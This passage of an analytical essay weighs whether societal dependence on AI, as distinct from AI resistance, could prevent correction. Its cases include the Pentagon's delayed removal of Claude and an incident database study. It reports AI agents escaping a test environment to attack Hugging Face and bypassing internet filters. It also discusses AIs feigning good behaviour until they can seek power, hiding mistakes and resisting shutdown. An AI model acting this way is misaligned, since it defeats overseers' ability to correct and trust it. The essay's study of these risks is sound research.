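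The final rulings split in the same way. In the California case, Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the Washington majority read the law in their case as covering a risk from anyone, hostile or not (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

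The majority cited two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

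The six months ended in late August with Claude still in use. The timetable had already slipped. In July, TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, which it described as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline. By late September the deadline was the end of that month.

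On Monday 5 October the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave the same statement to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The announcement came 220 days after the original order and more than five weeks after the original deadline.

Accounts of those 220 days conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources, who included former officials and contractors, said Claude was still in use in the last days of September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Several described Claude as part of Maven.

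Michael was defending a policy he was helping to carry out, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. His 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what he was counting. If he was counting workloads, a tool for summarising memos would count as much as a tool for finding targets, and the hardest workloads to move would probably be moved last.

The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and opinions of these replacements also differ. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. A former senior official told the BBC that people had worried about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the length of the process as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play".

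One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about functions missing from GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work. Users could not build agents or connect other software, and the platform had no access to the official's inbox. Those limits would have slowed Claude too, so the comparison does not measure the effect of losing it.

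Dependence is an obvious explanation for the delay, and Kahn's account supports it, but the BBC found no clear reason and other explanations are possible. Commanders at war may refuse to change tools that they could easily replace in peacetime. The designation that the Washington court left in place allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude throughout the delay, but any officials who expected Anthropic to win or settle had little reason to hurry.

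Officials may also not have believed that Claude was dangerous. Lin observed that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The department said it feared Claude might refuse an order in combat, yet the BBC reported that the department relied on Claude in combat for months. Either a high C or a low estimate of p would explain that. The case would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment if the officials had clearly feared the system.

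Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, after three days of use, whereas the Pentagon had used Claude for two years. Anthropic could also disable Fable 5 itself, and it left customers to find their own replacement. The Pentagon had to alter software that other companies ran, some of it on classified networks, while keeping the work going. It also had to direct contractors piecemeal because, as Mondaq notes, they have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

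Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because another company might have overtaken it. If the Pentagon had already been running two or three models in Maven, it could probably have dropped one much faster.

### GPT-4o and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in 2026.

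Users were attached to the old model itself, so measuring their dependence by the work they could no longer do would have revealed little of it. OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency, and restoring the model cost it much less than losing subscribers would have. Its retreat is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if it had thought the model dangerous. The protest also only delayed the withdrawal. Even so, it shows how quickly a company may reverse a withdrawal when its own customers object, and a regulator who orders one should expect the same complaints.

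OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came earlier in development, mostly before the public was using the models involved. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

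The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped that run. The company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to a series of incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the company to judge when the pause should end.

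Neither pause tests dependence, because the press understood even the second as a pause in training. If OpenAI had also switched off tool use in products that businesses relied on, hospitals and insurers would have objected as well as investors.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In all of these cases, somebody acted. To find out how common that is, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms kept by a nonprofit. He developed his method on 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and coded the remaining 1,400. He excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

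| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

The last row shows the kind of stop closest to a kill switch, which is also the rarest. Most of the other stops came from an institution with the power to act. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

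The 80% figure depends a lot on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop because the harm was already over. Yet he does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving car tests after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The database is also a list of things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include cases where an operator noticed a problem and quietly switched a system off before anyone was hurt.

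Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that nobody stopped. He found that stopping them was possible in principle in every case. In 340 cases, somebody could have done so with means and powers that already existed. In the other 632, either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing.

The 340 cases matter most for the question of dependence. They are 28% of all the incidents, and fear of the consequences could explain some of them. But the coding does not record why people held back, so a hospital that was afraid to switch off its AI would look the same in these data as one that never noticed the harm.

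Dependence could also help explain why some AI systems have no institution with the authority to review or withdraw them, since people who rely on a system have little reason to create one. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, for years while critics documented its errors and racial bias, and no institution existed to review or withdraw it.

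What was missing varied sharply with the kind of harm and the kind of system.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
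| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 cases in different ways. For most kinds of harm, an engineer could have stopped the system, but nobody had the power to make that happen. For physical harms and agentic systems, the means of stopping them usually did not exist. For example, a car that could not recognise a white lorry against a bright sky could not detect that it needed to brake.

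The agentic row covers much more than software. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The figures are therefore a poor guide to AI that manages a company's purchasing or a hospital's rotas.

The finding about missing authority also depends on how the coding rules classify deepfakes and other harmful content that spreads through online platforms. The rules count these cases as legal gaps because no law obliged anyone to act across borders. They also include the caveat that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and a reader who gave that more weight would classify many of these cases as technical gaps instead.

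Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify all 1,400 incidents. Each followed the same fixed instructions without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of the incidents he kept. Some of that agreement may be luck, because two coders will often agree by chance when most incidents have the same answer.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Here it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed in only 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa can understate how reliable coders are when one answer is much more common than the others, but these figures are still modest for such important judgements.

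Perez settled the disagreements using rules he registered after looking at the disagreements in a sample of 200, but before applying the rules to the whole set. He decided disputed cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He also chose 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five. These 24 were too few and too selectively chosen to give an error rate for the rest, but they show that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake. There is no agreement figure for whether authority or technology was missing, the finding most likely to influence lawmakers.

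The broad pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. It holds when the analysis includes only the cases on which both models agreed. Settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

The more autonomous a system was, the more likely someone was to stop it. The share of systems stopped rose from 18% for non-agentic systems to 23% for those that assist a human decision and 32% for agentic ones. Institutions may be warier of machines that act alone, or such machines may be more dangerous, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Coders also found autonomy one of the harder things to judge. Still, the result does not support the idea that people are already less willing to stop more autonomous systems.

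Only two of the 1,213 incidents involve resistance to a stop. In 2022 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither system was necessarily protecting itself, so the number of deliberate cases may be lower than two. The incidents run only to May 2026, so they exclude an attack two months later, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

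## Whether dependence can replace resistance in the argument for catastrophe

Nobody stopped the harmful system in four-fifths of the incidents that Perez coded, but none of those incidents came close to threatening humanity. Leaving a system running is catastrophic only if the system does catastrophic harm. In the classic argument for AI risk, the assumption that an AI seeks power explains both why it does that harm and why people can't end it. Dependence explains only why people would leave the system running, so an argument based on it needs another reason to expect catastrophic harm.

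### The classic argument in six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into premises that readers can question one at a time. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true. In shortened form, they say that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
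2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
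6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He described the estimate as highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Resistance isn't a separate premise in this list. It matters most between the fourth and fifth premises, when systems have already done enormous damage and people are trying to correct them. Carlsmith compares this with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would be trying to spread and to avoid the clean-up crew. Even so, he gave the fifth premise 40%, so he thought people would probably avoid total disempowerment after such an AI had begun to cause serious damage.

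Power-seeking and entrenchment therefore both explain why people fail to end the harm, but only power-seeking explains why the systems do harm and why the harm spreads.

The resistance premise also has serious critics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but argues that this is not enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems to want power so much, or care so little about anything else, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Thorstad examines a leading informal argument and a leading mathematical one, and concludes that neither shows this.

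He agrees that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he doubts that such mistakes would become catastrophic in systems that understand language and morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a moral question may not predict what it does during a long task with access to tools. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown or correction in tests, but such a system need not have any goal that would lead it to disempower everyone.

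Entrenchment avoids this dispute because it doesn't require the AI to have any particular goals. It is a logically weaker premise, meaning that it claims less, so it is easier to accept. But the argument then needs extra premises to reach the same conclusion.

### The argument with entrenchment in its place

A version based on dependence could run as follows:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that can do much of society's essential work.
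2. People will have strong incentives to hand that work over, and correction will become more costly as they do so.
3. Some of these systems, alone or together, will do serious harm for as long as they run, although none of them plans to harm people or resists correction.
4. The people able to correct the systems will not do so while the harm is still reversible, because they think correction would cost too much, cannot agree on it or do not recognise the harm.
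5. The harm will grow until it kills or permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the evidence about skills, switching costs, interdependence and vested interests supports the second premise, and some supports the fourth. The evidence does not show that useful AI systems will do harm on this scale.

AI could cause harm in several ways without a hostile plan of its own. An AI might faithfully pursue a badly chosen target, such as the highest possible crop yield, and use up the groundwater that later harvests need. Thousands of copies of one model might make the same mistake at once. A government might use an obedient system to suppress its opponents. Competition might push companies to use up resources that people need, as in the production web.

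Whatever the source of the harm, the system has to remain useful despite it. Carlsmith points out that even careless companies have no reason to deploy a product that obviously doesn't work. A hospital would quickly abandon a scheduling system that left its wards without nurses. The harm is more likely to continue if it falls on people other than the users, appears years later or is a side effect of something the users want.

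The harm must also be permanent, which is a demanding condition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They require separate evidence for every step towards each outcome. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt. An argument that extinction would follow has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

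Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster if people handed over more and more important decisions and gradually lost the knowledge and institutions they would need to take them back. The harm and the obstacle to correction would then be largely the same thing, so the argument would not need a separate source of harm. The version with entrenchment therefore explains how people might lose their influence much better than it explains how they might all die. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over decisions is not enough to establish disempowerment, because people may keep alternatives and a practical right to change their minds.

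### An obstacle that does not fight back

Preparation is more reliable against dependence than against an AI that resists correction. Suppose the hospital group decides that its dependence has become dangerous. It rehires some schedulers, keeps a rival system on standby and practises working without AI, and over three years the cost of stopping falls from £30 million to £10 million. The AI does nothing to undo this work, whereas one that resisted correction might notice the preparations and delay them, or act before the hospitals had finished.

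The cost of correction is also finite. Britain has about 69 million people. If its government valued each life at £2 million, roughly the figure British transport planners use, the loss of the whole population would amount to £138 trillion, or about 46 years of national output. Withdrawing the AI at a cost of a tenth of one year's output would then be worthwhile if it removed a risk of extinction greater than about 0.2%. Counting future generations or people in other countries would lower that threshold.

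Carlsmith's original 5% would be more than 20 times this threshold. But the cost of withdrawing AI may not be what stops governments from doing so. They may think the probability is much lower, or that withdrawing today's systems would do little to prevent a danger from later ones. Many also expect other countries to keep using AI.

Resistance has no similar limit. If an AI had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, people might be unable to remove it without doing more damage than they would willingly accept. Carlsmith mentions shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers as extreme measures that might then be necessary. Dependence is comparable only if withdrawing the AI would itself kill a large part of the population, as Kaczynski assumed.

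### The closures of 2020

People have accepted large economic losses to prevent a visible harm. British output fell by about a fifth in April 2020, the first full month of the first Covid-19 lockdown, and by about a tenth over the whole year. That annual loss is close to the 10.5% loss in the worked example, in which an economy suddenly loses nine-tenths of its AI services.

The correction condition helps explain the decision. In March 2020, a model from Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the epidemic. At £2 million a life, that is a harm of about £1 trillion. The year's lost output was roughly £220 billion, so closures on this scale were worthwhile if they prevented more than about a fifth of those deaths. This comparison leaves out damage to children's schooling and other medical care. It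 also includes some output that would have been lost without government orders, since many people would have stayed at home anyway.

The 2020 closures are good evidence that modern societies can bring themselves to stop something their economies rely on. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, part of a series of essays that express their authors' own views, comes close to claiming that they can't. It describes how the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute when Thomas Edison died in 1931, but settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights after critics objected that a cutoff would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk. The essay predicts organised opposition to any shutdown that would cost lives and billions of dollars. There was opposition in 2020, but most governments still imposed closures that cost far more.

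But the closures were easier than withdrawing AI would be, for several reasons. Italian hospitals were already overwhelmed when Britain closed, so serious harm was almost certain, whereas people debate whether the risk from AI is 1% or 5%. Each country could protect many of its own people without waiting for the rest of the world. Governments also kept food, power and hospitals running, and paid most of the wages of workers they had sent home, including almost 9 million in Britain at the peak. Many others kept working online. Withdrawing AI might interrupt the same services that made the closures bearable.

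The closures were also temporary. People may accept a loss for three months that they would reject permanently, and support for restrictions weakened as the pandemic went on. The closures therefore show that when the danger is obvious, C can be very high without preventing a temporary stop.

### CFCs and leaded petrol

In two older cases, people had to decide whether to give up something useful permanently. CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, damaged the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Leaded petrol helped engines run smoothly but released lead, which harms children's brains.

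| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent scientific warning | 1974 | 1925 |
| Early US limits | 1978 | 1973 |
| End in most rich countries | 1996 | About 1986 to 2000 |
| End in the last countries | 2010 | 2021 |
| Time from warning to end | 36 years | 96 years |

Most countries agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Producers had also changed their position. DuPont, the largest, had opposed limits for years but was developing substitutes, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Refineries could also make suitable petrol without lead, which new cars with catalytic converters needed.

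Both cases show that an entrenched technology can be removed, but that removal can take decades even when substitutes exist and the product can't resist. The argument for catastrophe depends on whether correction comes before the harm is permanent. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in about the 2060s, so the 36 years it took to end CFC production were not too long. Many children harmed by lead before 2021 will never fully recover, though humanity survived the delay. If an AI-related harm became permanent after 20 years, a correction as slow as in either case would come too late.

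Both technologies are also successes, so they are a biased sample. Carlsmith's less encouraging example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began forming in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs, and most of the harm from each country's emissions fell on other people or later generations.

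Societies can also reject a technology too readily. Carlsmith suggests that countries such as the United States may have done more harm than good by cutting back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents. A frightening incident can therefore outweigh entrenchment, even when the evidence does not justify giving the technology up.

### Human defenders and harm in small steps

The people who benefit from an entrenched AI adapt to defeat attempts to correct it, even though the AI itself doesn't. For about four decades, Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose work the leaded petrol industry paid for, dominated research on the fuel's health effects. Lawyers can challenge an order to stop an AI system, and lobbyists can delay the law that would authorise such an order. Both can use the AI to help them, even if it has no preference about the result. Together, these human defenders might do much of what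 a moderately capable AI would do to resist correction.

Unlike an AI that resists shutdown, most people who defend an AI system have an important reason to give way, because they want to live. A chief executive who became convinced that her product would kill her family would have a strong reason to stop selling it. A government can also compensate people who lose money when a system closes, as it might pay a company to shut a polluting factory. These remedies may fail if the defenders think the danger is imaginary or will come after their lifetimes. But they are at least available, while an AI that wanted to keep running might accept no offer.

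Human defenders are more effective when the harm arrives gradually, but governments that look only a few years ahead can still fail to stop it. Suppose an AI system permanently reduces national output by one percentage point in its first year and by one more point in every further year it runs, and that stopping it would cost 20% of one year's output. A government that looks five years ahead counts extra losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, or 15 in total, so it leaves the system running. After the next election, its successor faces the same calculation and makes the same choice. After six such terms, annual output is 30 points lower. A government that looked 20 years ahead would have counted 210 points of loss and stopped the system at the start.

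No one in this example hides anything or doubts the evidence. The failure comes entirely from looking only five years ahead, so a longer view would correct it. The harm in the example is also as easy to measure as output, but in practice people disagree about how to measure the loss of influence, trust or independence.

Gradual harm can also weaken the means of correction. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a "capacity cascade" in governments that use very advanced AI, in which each visible crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work. The experts who could have foreseen slower dangers leave, and rebuilding their departments has to compete with the next emergency. Eventually, officials still have the formal authority to overrule the AI but have no one who could tell them when to use it.

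In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to regain control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. He chose the equations himself and did not fit them to the history of any real institution, so these figures are not a forecast. The mechanism is plausible on a smaller scale, as in the example of the hospital that loses its schedulers. But governments can also rebuild lost expertise after a shock, as many did in public health after 2020.

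### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of catastrophe without resistance. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. A government that let its citizens starve would soon have no taxpayers or soldiers. If AI did the work instead, people might continue to vote and buy things for a time, but the institutions would have much less reason to meet people's needs.

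Wages account for about 60% of US output, and consumer spending for about 70%. People can buy what they want mainly because other people pay them to work. If AI replaced most workers, that income would go to whoever owned the AI unless governments redistributed it. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would make workers even easier to replace.

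Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of economic power from an absolute one. Suppose people's income starts equal to the whole economy and grows by 2% a year, while the economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, people have 2.7 times as much money but receive only 2.3% of all income, a relative loss that leaves most production serving other purposes. If the prices of land and energy also rose by 5% a year, people's income would buy less than a quarter as much of either as it did at the start. That would be an absolute loss, and people might struggle to afford food or a home even though the economy was enormously rich.

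In culture, AI systems would produce more of what people read and watch, and would become companions to some people. Ideas would then spread because they suited these systems and their owners, whether or not they were good for people. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens satisfied, and AI could help it influence what they believed.

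Problems in one area would make problems in the others harder to correct. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of their profits persuading politicians and the public to refuse. People normally use politics to correct the economy, or public pressure to correct politics, but in this account they would be losing influence over the economy, politics and public opinion at once.

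Under the correction condition, a government in this position might leave the systems running even if C were low, because officials would no longer count most of the public's losses as part of H once they stopped depending on the public. This is the best reason to think entrenchment could be as dangerous as resistance. Preparing a fallback lowers C, but it doesn't give the government a reason to care about those losses.

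Oil states offer a rough test. Governments that rely largely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are authoritarian. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so strong institutions may survive when the state needs less money from its people. The test is incomplete because even the richest oil state still needs people to work in its ministries, hospitals and army, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which the state would no longer need those workers.

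Their argument also depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. If people remained essential to even a few important jobs, those workers could strike, and the state would have to listen to them. The step from losing influence to extinction is much less certain than the loss of influence itself. People with 2.3% of an enormous economy might still own land, vote and have enough to eat. Kulveit and colleagues would count even this comfortable outcome as a great loss of human potential, but readers who disagree will reject the argument's last premise.

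### Erosion of control and passive loss of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a work on national security, describes a similar "erosion of control" in which AI first writes emails, then runs projects and departments, and finally manages supply chains too large for anyone to follow. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would take away their livelihoods. Armies have a further reason to keep AI, because a force that gave it up could lose to one that had not.

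Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. The comparison supports their claim about how disruptive a shutdown would be, but rich countries have depended on electricity for about a century without losing control of their future to the grid. Dependence is dangerous only if the thing people depend on does serious harm or takes over their decisions. Unlike the grid, AI does make decisions, so the argument rests on how well those decisions serve people and whether anyone can still change them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this process in four paragraphs and do not estimate how likely it is or how long it would take.

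The erosion of control through dependence can be treated as a structural way of losing control, separate from the deliberate release of a dangerous AI and from an accident in which AI systems improve one another too quickly. It resembles what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully supervising a system. In the argument for catastrophe, passive loss of control mainly explains why people don't recognise the harm, and entrenchment explains why they don't act once they recognise it.

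### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual accounts treat society as passive. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but he argues that they don't allow enough for feedback that works against it, such as protest, new laws or public refusal to use a product.

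People who lose their jobs or independence usually object. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička expects skilled professionals to organise more effectively than these workers could, and points to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Fear of advanced AI might even change its development before such systems exist. He calls a social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the expected technological turning point.

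He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of its economy and public debate. These differences matter because the argument requires almost all of humanity to lose its influence. A region that adopted AI more slowly could show the others what they had lost, and would still have people who could do the work without AI. But slower regions might fall behind in wealth and military strength, and then adopt AI to catch up.

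Jedlička gives better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and he acknowledges that their direct effect was often short-lived. He also expects workers and companies that rely on AI to form a powerful "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend it. A conflict between this bloc and its opponents could end in effective regulation, but a failed revolt might strengthen the existing arrangements. He warns against survivorship bias, because having escaped earlier technological traps does not guarantee that societies will escape one involving machines more intelligent than people.

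The objection is therefore strong against any forecast of a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness, but weaker against the claim that such a slide is possible. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the slide and coordinate against it, and reply that pressure in each part of society would weaken attempts at correction in the others. Neither paper measures how strong the opposing forces are. The public hostility to AI in the 2026 elections fits Jedlička's account, while the industry's large donations fit that of Kulveit and colleagues.

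Carlsmith thinks that serious incidents involving a resisting AI could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that especially frightening ones might produce bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. The same responses should be easier to achieve against systems that do not hide their faults or fight back. The main exception is harm that never produces a frightening incident, which is the kind of harm that gradual accounts describe.

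### Dependence first, resistance later

Dependence could also help a system that eventually resists, so the two routes are compatible. According to MIRI's essay, people would willingly give an AI access to whatever it could improve, so it would not have to seize control of the economy. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running many important services, because the most capable system would usually be the most useful.

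The essay gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Once people are used to the higher figure, removing the AI feels like causing another 100 deaths a week rather than returning to normal. If a better model raises the figure to 300, removing all AI would mean 200 more deaths a week. The essay concludes that people would fail to stop the system while they still could, because the danger would remain ambiguous while the harm from stopping it kept growing.

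Competition would make careful supervision harder too. In another of the essay's examples, two investment firms use equally good AI systems. One firm's staff study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other firm follows the AI blindly and makes many more trades. If the AI really is better than human traders, the careless firm earns more. If such a system later developed hostile aims, the firms most willing to obey it would already have grown the fastest.

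Carlsmith describes how an AI might go from helping people to resisting them. A system with long-term goals of its own could behave well for years after deployment, because openly seeking power would lead people to correct it. It might seek power once it had a better chance of success. He also mentions cases in which people know that an AI has gained power improperly but are unwilling to accept what they would lose by taking it back. They might then share power with it, which he considers dire and possibly unstable, since the AI could continue to gain power.

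His probabilities can be used to estimate roughly how much dependence could add to the risk. If dependence raised the chance that power-seeking would grow to full disempowerment from 40% to 60%, and his other figures stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would rise from about 5% to about 8%. The 60% is invented, but the calculation shows that dependence can raise the risk substantially even if it can't cause a catastrophe by itself.

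This combined route still requires an AI that resists, so Thorstad's objection applies to it, but it requires less resistance. A system that people are already protecting might only need to avoid alarming them, without having to copy itself, hide or defeat anyone. Even a mild tendency to conceal its mistakes could be enough if the people responsible for it were already looking for reasons to keep it running.

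Widespread use could also help prevent catastrophe by exposing problems early. Less capable systems are more likely to misbehave in ways that people notice, and using them in many places creates more chances to see it. Carlsmith calls such incidents warning shots. He doubts that they would be enough, partly because developers might correct the visible behaviour without correcting its cause. If trainers penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn only to avoid the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what people will notice, so fewer incidents could mean either that the problem was solved or that it had become harder to see.

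The combined route is easier to interrupt if people often replace one model with another. MIRI's essay notes that AI is making it cheaper to convert old data and rebuild software, which reduces switching costs. A model used for only six months would have little time to exploit people's reliance on it. But if its successors came from the same kind of training and had the same hidden aims, replacing it would leave people just as exposed, because each new model would take over everything they had entrusted to the last.

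## Measures that keep withdrawal possible

A hospital that replaced its AI model every six months would still need a way to switch off the current model, and a way to care for its patients once that model was off. Most laws and bills about stopping AI deal with switching it off. Rules for banks and cloud computing come closer to covering what happens afterwards, because they require customers or suppliers to prepare for the end of a contract.

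### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or triage emergency patients. Under Article 14(4)(e), suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, an organisation with reason to think that a high-risk system it uses endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

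An escalator is usually in a safe state when it stands still, but for a triage system, a safe state might mean that nurses have an up-to-date list of waiting patients and can rank them without the AI. Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 14 also doesn't require the hospital to employ enough nurses to do the ranking. Legislators have postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

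Other countries have done less. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven. This count gives a law covering 27 countries the same weight as a narrow one, so it doesn't measure how many AI systems the requirements cover. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

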